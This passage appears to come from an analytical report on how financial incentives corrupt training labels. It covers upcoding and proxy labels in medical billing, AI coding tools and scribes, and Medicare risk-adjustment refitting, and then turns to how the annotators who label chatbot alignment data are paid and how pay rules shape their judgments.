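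Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same records, with different labels. One predicted total spending, another predicted avoidable spending on emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. Each model also predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. The models differed most in how well they identified expensive patients. The 3 percent of patients ranked highest by the spending model accounted for 16.5 percent of all costs, compared with 12.1 percent for the model trained on chronic conditions. *AI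 health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the corrected algorithm they later developed was much fairer and more accurate. It also notes that the original findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical center.

This was a proxy-label failure, not upcoding. The model would have failed even with accurate spending figures, because the developer had chosen a label that didn't measure need. Black patients' lower spending probably had several causes, including distrust of doctors, discrimination, and barriers such as transport and work. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients with Black doctors accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

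Switching the label to a count of chronic conditions could cause trouble where diagnoses earn money. The count depends on someone diagnosing and recording the conditions, so among private Medicare plans, a model trained on it would tend to rate members as needier if their plan records more diagnoses. The count can also miss illness in patients who rarely see a doctor. The blood pressure readings and laboratory results are therefore particularly valuable evidence, because insurers aren't paid according to them.

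### Comparing billing codes with chart review

Researchers could directly test how billing codes affect a model by training it twice on the same patients, once with the codes as labels and once with diagnoses that independent reviewers had confirmed from the charts. They would then test both versions against the charts. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a good candidate because its code can move a hospital stay into a better-paid group.

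If upcoding were the main problem, we would expect too many sepsis codes. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* found far too few in a comparison with chart reviews:

| | Chart review | Billing codes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with severe sepsis | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Share of those patients who died in the hospital | 27.8% | 41.9% |

Codes identified only 34.4 percent (95 percent interval, 21.6 to 49.9) of the severe cases that reviewers found. Reviewers confirmed 83.3 percent of the coded cases. In 1,000 patients, there would be about 21 missed cases and two or three false codes, so a model trained on these codes would estimate less than half the true risk. The death rates also suggest that doctors or coders mainly recorded the worst cases, though the intervals overlap. If so, the model would be weakest on milder cases, where a warning might do the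 most good. The codes mostly under-record severe cases, which is the opposite of what upcoding produces.

The accuracy of sepsis codes varies widely. *Validity of administrative data in recording sepsis*, a systematic review, includes a Swedish study in which codes identified 17 percent of cases under one definition and 53 percent under another. The review also includes an American study of surgical patients, in which chart reviewers confirmed 53 percent of sepsis codes at Veterans Affairs hospitals and 41 percent at community hospitals. Veterans Affairs hospitals depend much less on payment for each stay, so the difference is in the direction we would expect if incentives affected coding. But the samples contained only 112 and 164 cases, and the hospitals differ in many other ways.

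Some researchers have designed their methods to account for missing codes. *Positive and unlabeled learning from hospital administrative data* trains a sepsis model on coded cases as definite positives and treats all other patients as unlabeled instead of healthy. This is a sensible way to handle under-recording, but it would handle upcoding poorly because it relies on the positive labels being right. In one of its evaluations, the positive cases in the test set come from the same kind of codes, so the model could be scored as correct for predicting a false code.

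*Early Detection of Septic Shock Onset Using Interpretable Machine Learners* comes closer to a direct test. It compares models built on patients whom billing codes identified as having septic shock with models built on patients who met clinical criteria from CMS. But any difference between them could come from missed cases, honest mistakes or upcoding. The clinical criteria are also a rule, not a reviewer's judgment of each chart.

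A model's measured accuracy can vary with the clinical definition used to test it, even when none of the definitions depends on billing. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a widely used model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, on 198,494 hospital visits. The model had learned from a research definition called Sepsis-3, which 2.9 percent of the visits met, while 1.2 percent met the definition used for hospital quality reporting. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model scored the sepsis patient higher 89 percent of the time under Sepsis-3, 94 percent under the quality-reporting definition and 85 percent under a third definition used for public health surveillance. Researchers comparing billing codes with charts would therefore have to choose one clinical definition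 first, or they might mistake a difference in definitions for an effect of billing.

None of these sepsis studies isolates the effect of upcoded labels on a clinical model. That would require reviewing the charts of patients whose codes affected payment and of similar patients whose codes didn't. Malnutrition would be a good condition to study this way, given the earlier estimate that about one in six malnutrition codes in private plans is false. Until someone runs such a test, researchers can only calculate the size of the effect in a real clinical model from estimated error rates.

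### What do automatic coding systems learn?

Some models read a doctor's note and suggest billing codes. Developers train or test them on the codes that human coders chose for past notes, so a high score shows that the model chooses codes much as those coders did.

Human coders often disagree. Shing, Moriarty and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, compared two teams that had coded the same 110 outpatient notes. On average, 73 percent of the codes chosen by either team were chosen by both. Independent clinical coders then removed every code they couldn't defend, and agreement rose only to 77 percent. For one patient, the two teams chose entirely different codes, all defensible. They coded the same constipation with different specificity, and one team coded the patient's quadriplegia while the other coded a missing vaccination. Medicare's payment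 categories include quadriplegia but not a missing vaccination, so both teams could be following the rules and still produce different payments.

Shing and colleagues call this systematic part of the disagreement "style". They describe it on ten scales, such as how many of a patient's conditions to code and whether to infer diagnoses from laboratory results. Without retraining Anthropic's Opus 4.8, they gave it each note along with a written description of a style. The table shows how closely the model's diagnosis codes matched the human ones in two of their five datasets, with 100 being a perfect match.

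| Style described to the model | Outpatient notes from several hospitals | Inpatient notes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 48.8 |
| Average style of that dataset | 55.2 | 46.1 |
| Most sparing on every scale | 51.1 | 10.7 |
| Most aggressive on every scale | 14.4 | 38.4 |

The model follows the coding style it is given. For the outpatient notes, most of the improvement came from coding sparingly, which suggests that the model would otherwise have listed many more codes than the hospitals' coders did. The inpatient records average 14.5 codes per patient, so coding sparingly makes the model match the coders' codes much less closely. Giving the model a description of the inpatient records' average style didn't help either. Shing and colleagues suspect that their scales for describing style, which they designed for outpatient notes with about two codes each, don't extend far enough.

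Older systems trained on inpatient codes did worse on outpatient notes, partly because they had learned only one set of coding habits. Two of them scored about 50 on inpatient notes but only 5 and 11 on the outpatient notes in the table. Differences in the notes themselves also contributed to the drop.

Shing and colleagues show that a system can adopt a local policy on what to code, whatever the reason for it, though they don't claim that payment causes differences in style. If a hospital's policy developed because certain diagnoses pay more, a system that imitates its coders would continue it without anyone deciding that it should. Some of the outpatient codes in the study may also have come from coders who already had AI assistance, so new systems may increasingly learn from the output of older ones.

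### Do AI scribes raise coding intensity?

AI scribes listen to a visit and draft the doctor's note, and some also suggest billing codes. Vendors first sold scribes as a way to save doctors time. *Policy brief*, an article on scribes and what it calls a coding arms race, describes a shift toward selling them as a source of revenue. In 2025, the company Ambience Healthcare advertised that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance".

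The best-controlled evidence comes from *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), a University of California, San Francisco study of 1,565 physicians from January 2023 to April 2025. During that time, 698 of them began using an AI scribe. The researchers compared the change in each adopter's billing with the change among physicians without scribes over the same weeks, measuring billing in relative value units, which Medicare uses to price services. Adopters billed 0.04 more units per visit and 1.81 more per week, worth about $3,044 a year per physician. They also saw 0.8 more patients a week, and insurers didn't reject their claims any more often.

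Most of the extra revenue probably came from seeing more patients. Physicians in the sample averaged roughly ten visits per week, so an increase of 0.04 units per visit would account for about 0.4 of the 1.81 units. Holmgren and colleagues couldn't tell whether the higher billing per visit reflected upcoding, more accurate coding or more services. The physicians also chose whether to use a scribe, and those who expected to benefit may have adopted first.

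Other reports give larger figures with weaker comparisons. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit, found that one health system earned $1,004 more per provider each month, according to *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026). This is about four times the San Francisco estimate. HIT Consultant reports that the same system billed 5 percent more visits at the highest of the five complexity levels. Axios cites a case study in which another scribe raised monthly revenue by as much as $1,000 per provider. Such case studies may well describe the most successful customers.

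Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* looked at six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for established patients. But the study had no comparison group, and scribes spread widely only toward the end of that period. New billing rules also changed how doctors choose a level in 2021. Trilliant Health's earlier work found that the most common of these higher levels had grown from 38.5 to 45.0 percent of visits across all physician offices between 2018 and 2023. Much of the increase in the six systems might therefore have happened without AI.

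Trilliant Health argues that fraud is an unlikely explanation because it would require a conspiracy among unrelated health systems or their vendors. That seems too strong, because hospitals that face the same payment rules and buy similar products could all start coding more aggressively without coordinating, and much of the additional coding could be lawful.

The people involved apparently disagree less in private about whether coding has increased. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) describes a January 2026 workshop the institute held for leaders from health systems, insurers, technology companies, investors and government. The institute's director, Caroline Pearson, has said that investors, insurers and providers all privately said scribes were clearly raising coding intensity, according to a news digest from Advisory Board (2026), a health care research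 firm. This is useful testimony from people with opposing interests, but it doesn't show how much of the increase is false.

A visit's level describes the complexity of the doctor's work, so these studies don't directly show an increase in false disease labels. They matter more for models that predict spending, like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied. If two equally sick patients see different doctors and only one doctor uses a scribe that raises the billed level, that doctor's patient will look more expensive and therefore needier.

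### The dispute over hospitals' AI coding tools

Claims about hospital diagnoses are more directly relevant to disease labels. Emerson (2026) reports in *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* that the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, estimated in September 2026 that a sharp rise in complex coding by hospitals had cost its members $942 million through 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), about 70 percent of this cost came from secondary diagnoses, which hospitals record in addition to the main reason for a stay. The association said that some of these diagnoses may be based on a single laboratory value, which makes them easy for AI tools to find.

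An earlier analysis by the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, an insurers' group, gives the clearest example. At hospitals where coding grew fastest, the share of maternity patients with a code for anemia after childbirth rose from 4.0 percent in the second quarter of 2022 to 12.3 percent in the first quarter of 2025, according to HealthLeaders. Digital Health Insights reports that transfusions did not increase significantly at the hospitals with the biggest jumps. *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Costs* describes this anemia as a serious condition that typically requires treatment such as transfusion, and concludes that "something is disconnected".

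But the codes could still be accurate. If a tool searches every patient's blood tests, most of the new cases it finds will be mild, and mild anemia usually needs iron tablets at most. The additional codes would then come from searching harder, as private Medicare plans do when they review charts, but they would still change what a model learns. If 4.0 percent of patients continued to have the kind of anemia that doctors coded in 2022, about two-thirds of the codes in 2025 would be for milder cases. A model trained on the older records would predict anemia that a doctor thought worth recording, while one trained on the newer records would mostly predict a low blood count.

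The evidence that AI caused the change is circumstantial. The growth coincided with the spread of AI coding tools. It was also concentrated in a tenth of the hospitals studied, which suggests a change in practice at those hospitals rather than a general decline in health. A convincing test would track hospitals before and after they adopted a tool and compare them with similar hospitals that didn't adopt one. The association's members pay the bills, so it also has a financial interest in the answer.

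Hospitals reject the accusation. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes rising coding intensity to older and sicker patients, changes in coding rules and the movement of simpler care out of hospitals. It cites a rise of about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are. That rise is weak evidence because the index is calculated from payment groups that diagnosis codes determine, so heavier coding would raise it too. An aging population also can't explain why anemia codes tripled among maternity patients in less than three years.

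The hospitals also argue that insurers who complain about upcoding do it themselves. As evidence, the fact sheet cites MedPAC's 2025 estimate of $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans. But that figure includes payments for correct diagnoses, so the hospitals are assuming that more codes mean false codes, which they object to when insurers do it.

Vendors say that their tools correct years of under-documentation, as LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. An expert quoted by HFMA, an association of health care finance managers, argues that many tools find conditions already in the record that clinicians had documented poorly. The sepsis study partly supports this, since its hospitals failed to code most of the severe cases. But that doesn't show that the codes hospitals are adding now are the ones that were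 missing. A tool that corrected records evenhandedly would add diagnoses that bring no extra payment as readily as those that do, and would remove unsupported codes. Comparing how often tools make each kind of change would be a fairly simple test, and vendors should have the data for it.

Insurers have responded with automation of their own. Many now identify doctors who bill unusually often for the top two visit levels and pay them for one level lower, which reduces the payment by about $50 per visit on average, according to Advisory Board. The American Hospital Association says insurers often do this without looking at the medical records. A researcher's labels could then depend on whether a file contains the level the doctor billed or the level the insurer paid, and both could be wrong.

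There is less evidence about the AI that insurers use to search charts for additional diagnoses. Trilliant Health mentions a Senate committee staff report with many examples of software generating more serious diagnoses for private Medicare plans. These examples show that the practice exists, but not how many more diagnoses AI adds than human reviewers would, or how many of those extra diagnoses are false.

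AI tools may also make false codes harder to detect. If the same product drafts the note and suggests the code, the two will usually agree even when both are wrong, and the code will pass an audit. Trilliant Health points out that scribes create a digital record of each visit, which could help auditors check claims. A recording could show whether the doctor and patient discussed a condition, though a laboratory result or an independent examination would be better evidence that the patient has it.

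## What would happen if Medicare's payment formula were fitted to insurers' own codes?

Medicare's payment formula is a model trained on billing records. CMS regresses spending on diagnoses using data from traditional Medicare, where doctors have little reason to record extra diagnoses. It then uses the resulting weights to pay private plans, which have a strong reason to record extra diagnoses.

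CMS has been developing a version of the formula fitted on insurers' own records of diagnoses and care, known as encounter data. In 2025 it said it could start phasing this version in as early as 2027, but it didn't propose one for that year, as Johnson told MedPAC's commissioners in March 2026. Instead, CMS proposed refitting the formula on newer records from traditional Medicare, with diagnoses from 2023 and spending from 2024. It then dropped that proposal to give insurers more time to adjust to the previous revision.

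This regression predicts spending from the codes, so gaming the codes affects it differently from how it affects a model trained to predict them.

### When would refitting reduce overpayments?

CMS has argued that fitting the formula on private plans' data would remove the need to correct for differences in coding. In a letter published by Brookings (2025), a Washington think tank, the economist Matthew Fiedler disagrees, using a simple model to show that a correction would still be needed and that refitting could even increase overpayments.

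Fiedler assumes that a person costs the same in either program, that neither program attracts sicker people, and that the formula contains only one diagnosis. The average overpayment for a private plan's member is then

overpayment = extra predicted cost of the diagnosis × gap in reporting

The extra predicted cost is the difference in average spending between people with and without the code. The gap is the share of people with the code in private plans minus the share in traditional Medicare. Refitting the formula changes the extra predicted cost but not the gap. The overpayment can't reach zero as long as private plans report the code for a larger share of people and those people cost more on average.

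Consider 100 people, of whom 20 would have the code in either program and cost $20,000 each. Private plans code ten more people, so the gap is 10 percent. The remaining 70 cost $6,000 each. The effect of refitting depends on what the extra ten cost:

| | Extra ten cost $6,000 each | Extra ten cost $20,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Extra predicted cost, fitted on traditional Medicare | $14,000 | $12,250 |
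| Overpayment per member | $1,400 | $1,225 |
| Extra predicted cost, fitted on private plans | $9,333 | $14,000 |
| Overpayment per member | $933 | $1,400 |

If the ten are no sicker than the 70, adding them to the coded group lowers its average spending from $20,000 to $15,333. The code then adds less to an insurer's payment, and the overpayment falls by a third.

If the ten are as sick as the 20, traditional Medicare's records leave them in the uncoded group and raise that group's average spending to $7,750. Private plans' records put them in the coded group, so the uncoded group's average drops to $6,000. The difference in average spending between the groups grows, and so does the overpayment.

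Fiedler expects the truth to lie between these extremes. Some of the extra diagnoses are invalid and others are probably mild, but the difference in coding is too large for invalid diagnoses to explain all of it. He concludes that only data can settle whether refitting would help.

His model gives some reason to expect that refitting would lower the overpayment. In the example, it does so unless the extra ten patients cost more than about $16,200 each. The rarer the diagnosis, the closer this threshold is to the full cost of the disease. If traditional Medicare codes 2 percent of people and private plans code 3 percent, refitting would raise the overpayment only if the extra patients cost almost as much as those already coded. When doctors joined corporate practices, their patients' risk scores rose by a quarter without any increase in care, which suggests that many extra codes add little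 cost.

Refitting would also limit the gain from adding more false codes. If private plans coded 20 healthy people instead of ten, the overpayment would double from $1,400 to $2,800 under the current weights, but would rise only from $933 to $1,400 under refitted weights.

### What carries over to gamed labels?

The regression has some protection against false codes because its outcome, spending, comes from a different source than the codes. Writing "heart failure" on a healthy person's record doesn't make that person need more care. When many such people have the code, their low spending reduces the code's weight. A model trained to predict the code itself isn't fitted to spending, so each false code counts as a correct answer.

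In both cases, though, the model learns what the code means in the records it was trained on. The refitted formula predicts $15,333 for a person with the code, although nobody in the example costs exactly that amount. The figure averages the costs of sick and healthy people who have the code, just as a clinical model's predictions mix real cases with false reports. The formula's prediction is accurate for the group as a whole but wrong for any insurer with a different mix of sick and healthy people under that code.

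### Are private plans' records a better guide to costs?

Coding aside, CMS has a reasonable argument for refitting the formula. Private plans manage care differently and have different members, so the relative cost of diabetes or cancer may differ between private plans and traditional Medicare. CMS expects the plans' own data to predict their relative costs better than traditional Medicare data does.

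The present formula doesn't seem to fully account for differences between plans. Johnson (2026), in *Accuracy of Medicare Advantage risk adjustment at the plan level*, divided each plan's 2024 bid by its average risk score and adjusted for geography. The adjusted bid at the 90th percentile was still 40 percent higher than the one at the 10th. If the scores captured all the differences in members' health, this gap would come only from efficiency, administrative costs, profit and forecasting. Some of it may reflect real differences in efficiency, so it doesn't show how inaccurate the formula is. Johnson thinks weights based on private plans' data could improve accuracy between plans, but warns that the incentive to code more would remain.

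Fiedler doubts that private spending is clearly the better standard. A plan might spend little on some patients because it cares for them efficiently, or because it gives them too little care in the hope that they will leave. In either case, a formula fitted to the plan's records would treat the low spending as the normal cost of the disease.

The spending records also have gaps. Many plans pay a medical group a fixed monthly sum per patient. If the sum is the same for everyone, a patient with diabetes appears to cost no more than a healthy one. Johnson notes that plans don't report these payments to CMS. CMS could instead price each service at traditional Medicare's rates, but only if the plan has submitted a record of it. The spending data that should expose false codes may therefore be least reliable for plans that pay doctors this way.

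### What would happen to the required reduction?

CMS appears to read the law as saying that refitting the formula would end the requirement to cut private plans' risk scores by at least 5.9 percent. According to Johnson, CMS has indicated that it doesn't intend to apply a coding adjustment after the refit.

CMS might still be able to make a coding adjustment under its general authority to adjust payments, but Fiedler foresees two difficulties. CMS now applies the legal minimum, and without one it would have to produce and defend its own estimate. Insurers could also sue, arguing that Congress had explicitly said when to adjust for coding and that CMS may not do so at other times.

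### How would payments to plans change?

Johnson compares several ways of using a formula fitted on private data. The results differ because risk scores enter the payment twice. CMS uses the scores of a plan's members to adjust the plan's benchmark, and it uses the scores of people in traditional Medicare to calculate what spending in a county would be for someone of average health. In the earlier example, a plan that bids $900 a month now receives $988.

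CMS could use the new formula for both programs and scale it so that private members' risk scores average 1.000. People in traditional Medicare, who have fewer codes, would average about 0.909. If spending in the county averages $1,000 for each of them, the benchmark for a person with a score of 1.0 becomes $1,000 / 0.909, or $1,100. The plan's risk score is lower than before, but its payment rises to $1,030. The entire increase comes from dropping the 5.9 percent reduction.

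*Revised Risk Adjustment Model Predicts Lower Medicare Advantage Risk Scores* (2026) describes a version of the formula that BRG, a consulting firm, fitted to private plans' data. The lower scores are weak evidence that refitting would save money, because payments also depend on what the same formula does to scores in traditional Medicare and on whether CMS keeps a coding adjustment.

Johnson's illustration assumes that private scores are still 10 percent too high after refitting. If refitting reduced this excess to 7 percent, the plan would receive about $1,010, still more than the $988 it receives now. The payment would fall back to $988 only if the excess were about 3.5 percent. In Fiedler's model, that would require about two-thirds of private plans' codes to be extra codes for people with no extra costs. Private plans report obesity 96 percent more often than traditional Medicare does.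 Even if all those additional codes were for people with no extra costs, they would make up only about half of private plans' obesity codes. Refitting and dropping the reduction together would probably raise payments under this design.

**Separate formulas.** CMS could instead use the new formula for private plans and the old one for traditional Medicare, and set the average score in each program to 1.0. The plan would then receive $965. Extra coding would no longer raise the average payment, so CMS would be right that it needed no further adjustment to prevent that.

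However, real differences in health between the programs would also disappear from the scores. If private members truly cost 3 percent more, the plan in the example would receive about $20 a month too little. Johnson expects such errors to be small at first, because MedPAC attributes nearly all of the difference in scores to coding. But that attribution depends on MedPAC's assumption that people with similar demographics are equally ill in both programs. Setting averages separately for groups such as people on Medicaid would help somewhat, but the error could grow if the two programs' populations became less alike.

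Insurers that code heavily would also still gain at the expense of those that don't. Suppose that two insurers have 100 members each, of whom 20 are sick and cost $20,000 and 80 are healthy and cost $6,000. One codes only the 20 sick members, and the other also codes 20 healthy ones:

| | Codes 20 members | Codes 40 members |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost per member | $8,800 | $8,800 |
| Payment under current weights, after the 5.9% reduction | $8,281 | $10,916 |
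| Payment under weights fitted on both insurers | $7,867 | $9,733 |

Refitting makes the average payment exactly right and narrows the gap between the insurers. But the accurate insurer is underpaid by $933 per member, up from $519. It could recover the money by adding 20 false codes of its own. The next refit would pay both insurers $8,800, and neither would have gained, but half the codes would be false. Anyone training a model of the disease on those records would have worse labels than before, even though Medicare's total payments were correct.

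CMS could also calculate benchmarks from what private plans spend. Johnson finds that this would remove the effects of extra coding and favorable selection on average payments. Total payments could rise or fall, depending on how CMS treated administrative costs, profit and the money for extra benefits. An insurer that coded more heavily than its competitors would still earn more.

| | Payment in the example | Extra coding raises average payments | Favorable selection raises average payments |
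|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | $988 | Yes | Yes |
| One formula for both programs | $1,030 | Yes | Yes |
| Separate formulas | $965 | No | Possibly |
| Private benchmarks as well | Could be higher or lower | No | No |

MedPAC had taken no position on these options as of March. In September, Johnson suggested that its staff could fit a formula on private data themselves to see how the weights change, and said a chapter in the June 2027 report was possible.

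### Would a machine-learning formula be harder to game?

Johnson also lists machine learning among the ways to improve the formula. More complex models may predict spending better, but it can be harder to see why they give a particular patient a high score.

A University of Pennsylvania team that includes MedPAC's chair, Amol Navathe, has built one such model, Franklin, as a direct replacement for the current formula. According to Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, the team trained it on a 20 percent sample of traditional Medicare claims from 2018. Its predictions explained 44 percent of the variation in individuals' 2019 costs, compared with 15 percent for the current formula. It was also more accurate for people with low costs, who account for most overpayments.

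The improvement is large, but individual accuracy isn't the payment system's main goal. Johnson explains that errors for individual members matter little if they cancel out within each plan. The team's simulations suggest that Franklin would reduce overpayments by $750 million to $3.25 billion a year, or about 1 to 4 percent of the roughly $79 billion that MedPAC attributes to coding and favorable selection in 2026.

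Penn LDI says that more accurate predictions would reduce the gains from both favorable selection and upcoding. The argument is convincing for selection, since a plan gains less from attracting cheaper members if the formula already predicts their low spending. It is weaker for upcoding, because that gain depends on how much one more code raises the prediction. In the example of 100 people, if the extra ten are as sick as the 20 already coded, the refitted formula predicts everyone's spending exactly, yet it pays $14,000 for the code, up from $12,250.

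Franklin relies on diagnosis codes, as the current formula does, so insurers could still raise their payments by adding codes. A flexible model might give little weight to a heart failure code that doesn't fit the patient's other diagnoses. That would reduce the reward for careless false codes, but an insurer could add the code only to the records of patients for whom it looked plausible. It could also run each patient's record through the model with and without a code to see how much the code would add to its payment. CMS could not easily prevent this by keeping the model secret, because insurers need to forecast their payments when they prepare bids.

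The effect on gaming would also depend on which codes the model used. Medicare deliberately leaves many diagnoses out of the current formula because doctors have wide discretion over recording them. If a new formula used those diagnoses to improve accuracy, insurers would have more codes they could add to raise their payments.

Daniel Shenfeld, the Franklin study's first author, told Penn LDI that the model isn't completely immune to gaming and that CMS would also need ways to detect and respond to upcoding. He also acknowledges that the closer payments come to actual spending, the less a plan keeps when it provides care more efficiently. *A Vision for Modernizing Medicare Risk Adjustment*, a September 2026 white paper from Duke-Margolis, similarly argues that better prediction alone should not guide reform.

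Medicare could also ignore diagnosis codes and infer patients' health from the care they receive. In a later letter to CMS, published by Brookings (2026), Fiedler warns that plans would then have a reason to provide whatever services raised the predictions. Patients might undergo tests or treatment they didn't need, whereas a false diagnosis code usually leaves their care unchanged. Even accurate records could then give a misleading picture of health, much as they could when Medicare's formula rewarded hospital stays.

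Fiedler sees more promise in adding to the diagnoses a few services that doctors are unlikely to provide inappropriately. CMS has done this with certain prescription drugs in its formula for individual and small-group insurance, and the drugs modestly improved the formula's predictions.

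## How are the people who label alignment data paid, and how do they respond?

An annotator who compares two chatbot answers normally earns the same whichever one they choose. Their income depends on how quickly they finish, whether a reviewer accepts the work and how long the project lasts. Pay can still distort their labels, but mostly by affecting how much effort they make and leading them to guess what the reviewer wants.

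### From the developer to the annotator

Developers often buy labels through other companies. Mercor, a San Francisco firm that investors value at $10 billion, supplies OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with tens of thousands of part-time contract professionals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). Google hires raters through Hitachi's GlobalLogic and other contractors. Someone who works with GlobalLogic's raters estimated in The Nation (2025) that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 people at seven to ten firms.

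The journalist Josh Dzieza described this chain from the workers' side in a feature that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 carries in translation as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). A former journalist whom he calls Katya lost her marketing work to AI and answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. The recruiter's link led to Mercor, where an AI system interviewed her. She had to accept a background check and install monitoring software. She then joined several hundred people writing requests a user might make, ideal answers, and rubrics, which are detailed checklists of what a good answer must contain. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Managers called the developer "the client" and never told her whose model she was training. The project stopped after two days, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over.

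Developers want a better model but cannot easily pay annotators based on how well it performs. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model's performance reflects the work of many annotators and becomes known only later, so it is weak evidence of whether any one annotator was careful. Vendors therefore have to pay for things they can observe, such as hours, finished tasks and a reviewer's approval.

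Pay varies enormously. GlobalLogic's U.S. raters earned $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026. The job board AITraining.jobs, which publishes *The AI Training Rate Card*, counted 3,988 open positions with a stated hourly rate on December 4, 2026. For law, medicine and finance, the median advertised rate ranged from $24 at one platform to $300 at another. These are advertised rates, and what people earn also depends on how many hours of work they get.

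Dzieza explains that developers turned to expensive experts because chatbots trained on ordinary ratings learned to sound clever but remained unreliable. Programming was an exception because a computer can check whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write rubrics describing good work. Developers can use one rubric to score many answers, so a careless line in it may do more damage than a careless comparison.

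### What do the pay rules reward?

Pay per task rewards speed. If a comparison pays $3, an annotator who spends ten minutes on each earns $18 an hour, and one who spends six minutes earns $30. Hourly pay removes this motive, but a time limit restores much of the pressure. One GlobalLogic rater who reviewed output from Google's Gemini had to complete dozens of tasks a day, with about ten minutes for each, according to Briefly's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, a summary of a Guardian investigation.

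A rater can judge in ten minutes whether an answer reads well, but often needs longer to find out whether it is true. OnLabor (2023) reports that people who rated answers from Google's Bard chatbot for as little as $14 an hour said they lacked the time and background to check answers about drug doses and state laws. Raters in this position can still submit labels on time, but they will probably favor the answer that sounds more confident or looks more complete.

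The complaint seems to be common. The labor groups AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed American data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. According to the union CWA, more than half of those who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short for accurate work, and 87 percent said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Unhappy workers may have been more likely to answer a union's survey, so these shares could be too high for the industry as a whole.

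Google told the Guardian that raters help measure how well its products work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". But according to Slashdot, internal documents that Wired saw suggest that GlobalLogic was using raters' work to train a system to rate answers automatically. Both accounts could be true, because ratings that never enter a model's training directly could still affect it if developers use them to choose between versions or to train the automatic rater that scores later models.

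Vendors often don't pay for waiting and training. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, who spent an average of 22.7 hours a week on their platforms and were unpaid for 7.8 of them. At that ratio, a nominal $10 an hour comes to about $6.50. Projects can also end without notice, so people have an incentive to work as long as they can while tasks last. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) includes a passage from Dzieza's feature in which workers who had just received a batch of tasks in the evening asked whether they could go to bed, got no reply and exchanged tips for staying awake. Katya accepted her second Mercor project on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before it began, and rated conversations until she had to sleep. Her hourly pay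 gave her no reason to rush, but she was judging a chatbot's tone while exhausted.

Review has a different effect because a rejection can cost a worker much more than one task's pay. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, a customer who rejects a task doesn't pay for it, and the worker's approval rating falls. Customers can refuse to hire anyone below a certain rating. One recent study accepted only people with approval rates above 98 percent, so a worker with 100 completed tasks would qualify with one rejection but not with two. Workers therefore have a reason to check their work, but also to avoid disputes. An annotator who thinks the less popular answer is better, and would have to argue for it, has an obvious reason to mark the more popular one.

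### When does pay for agreement change an honest answer?

Vendors can also pay or retain people according to how often their labels match those of other annotators, an expert or a hidden test item. But for many preference labels, careful people disagree about which answer is better.

Suppose that 70 percent of careful annotators prefer answer A and 30 percent prefer B. A reviewer drawn at random from the same population checks the label:

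| What the annotator does | Chance of agreeing with the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% |
| Marks the answer they prefer | 58% |
| Marks the answer they think most people prefer | 70% |

Suppose annotators are paid when they agree with another annotator, and 70 percent of them prefer response A while 30 percent prefer B. Two annotators who report their own preferences will agree 58 percent of the time (49 percent on A and 9 percent on B). An annotator who always guesses the majority view will agree with an honest partner 70 percent of the time. If everyone guesses this way, A wins every comparison, and the data no longer shows that some annotators preferred B.

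Low agreement also makes it hard to detect annotators who aren't trying. A vendor would need to check about 240 such items to distinguish an honest annotator, who agrees 58 percent of the time, from one who flips a coin. That sample gives a 5 percent chance of mistaking a coin-flipper for an honest annotator and an 80 percent chance of recognizing an honest one. If 90 percent of people preferred A, about 13 items would be enough. Liu and colleagues similarly conclude that expert checks, which they describe as the industry's usual method, perform poorly on preference labels because annotators can legitimately disagree with the expert.

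Liu and colleagues model carelessness as coin-flipping. A careful annotator prefers A with probability p. If an annotator is careful on a share η of the items, the chance that they mark A is

η × p + (1 − η) / 2

Suppose careful annotators prefer answer A 70 percent of the time. If annotators label half the items carefully and guess at random on the rest, A wins only 60 percent of the comparisons. Random guessing weakens every preference but never reverses one. Hurried annotators probably use shortcuts instead, such as picking the longer answer, the first one or the one with tidier formatting. These shortcuts would bias the labels in a consistent direction, as upcoding does in medical billing, although annotators don't earn more for choosing a longer answer.

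### Does better pay produce better labels?

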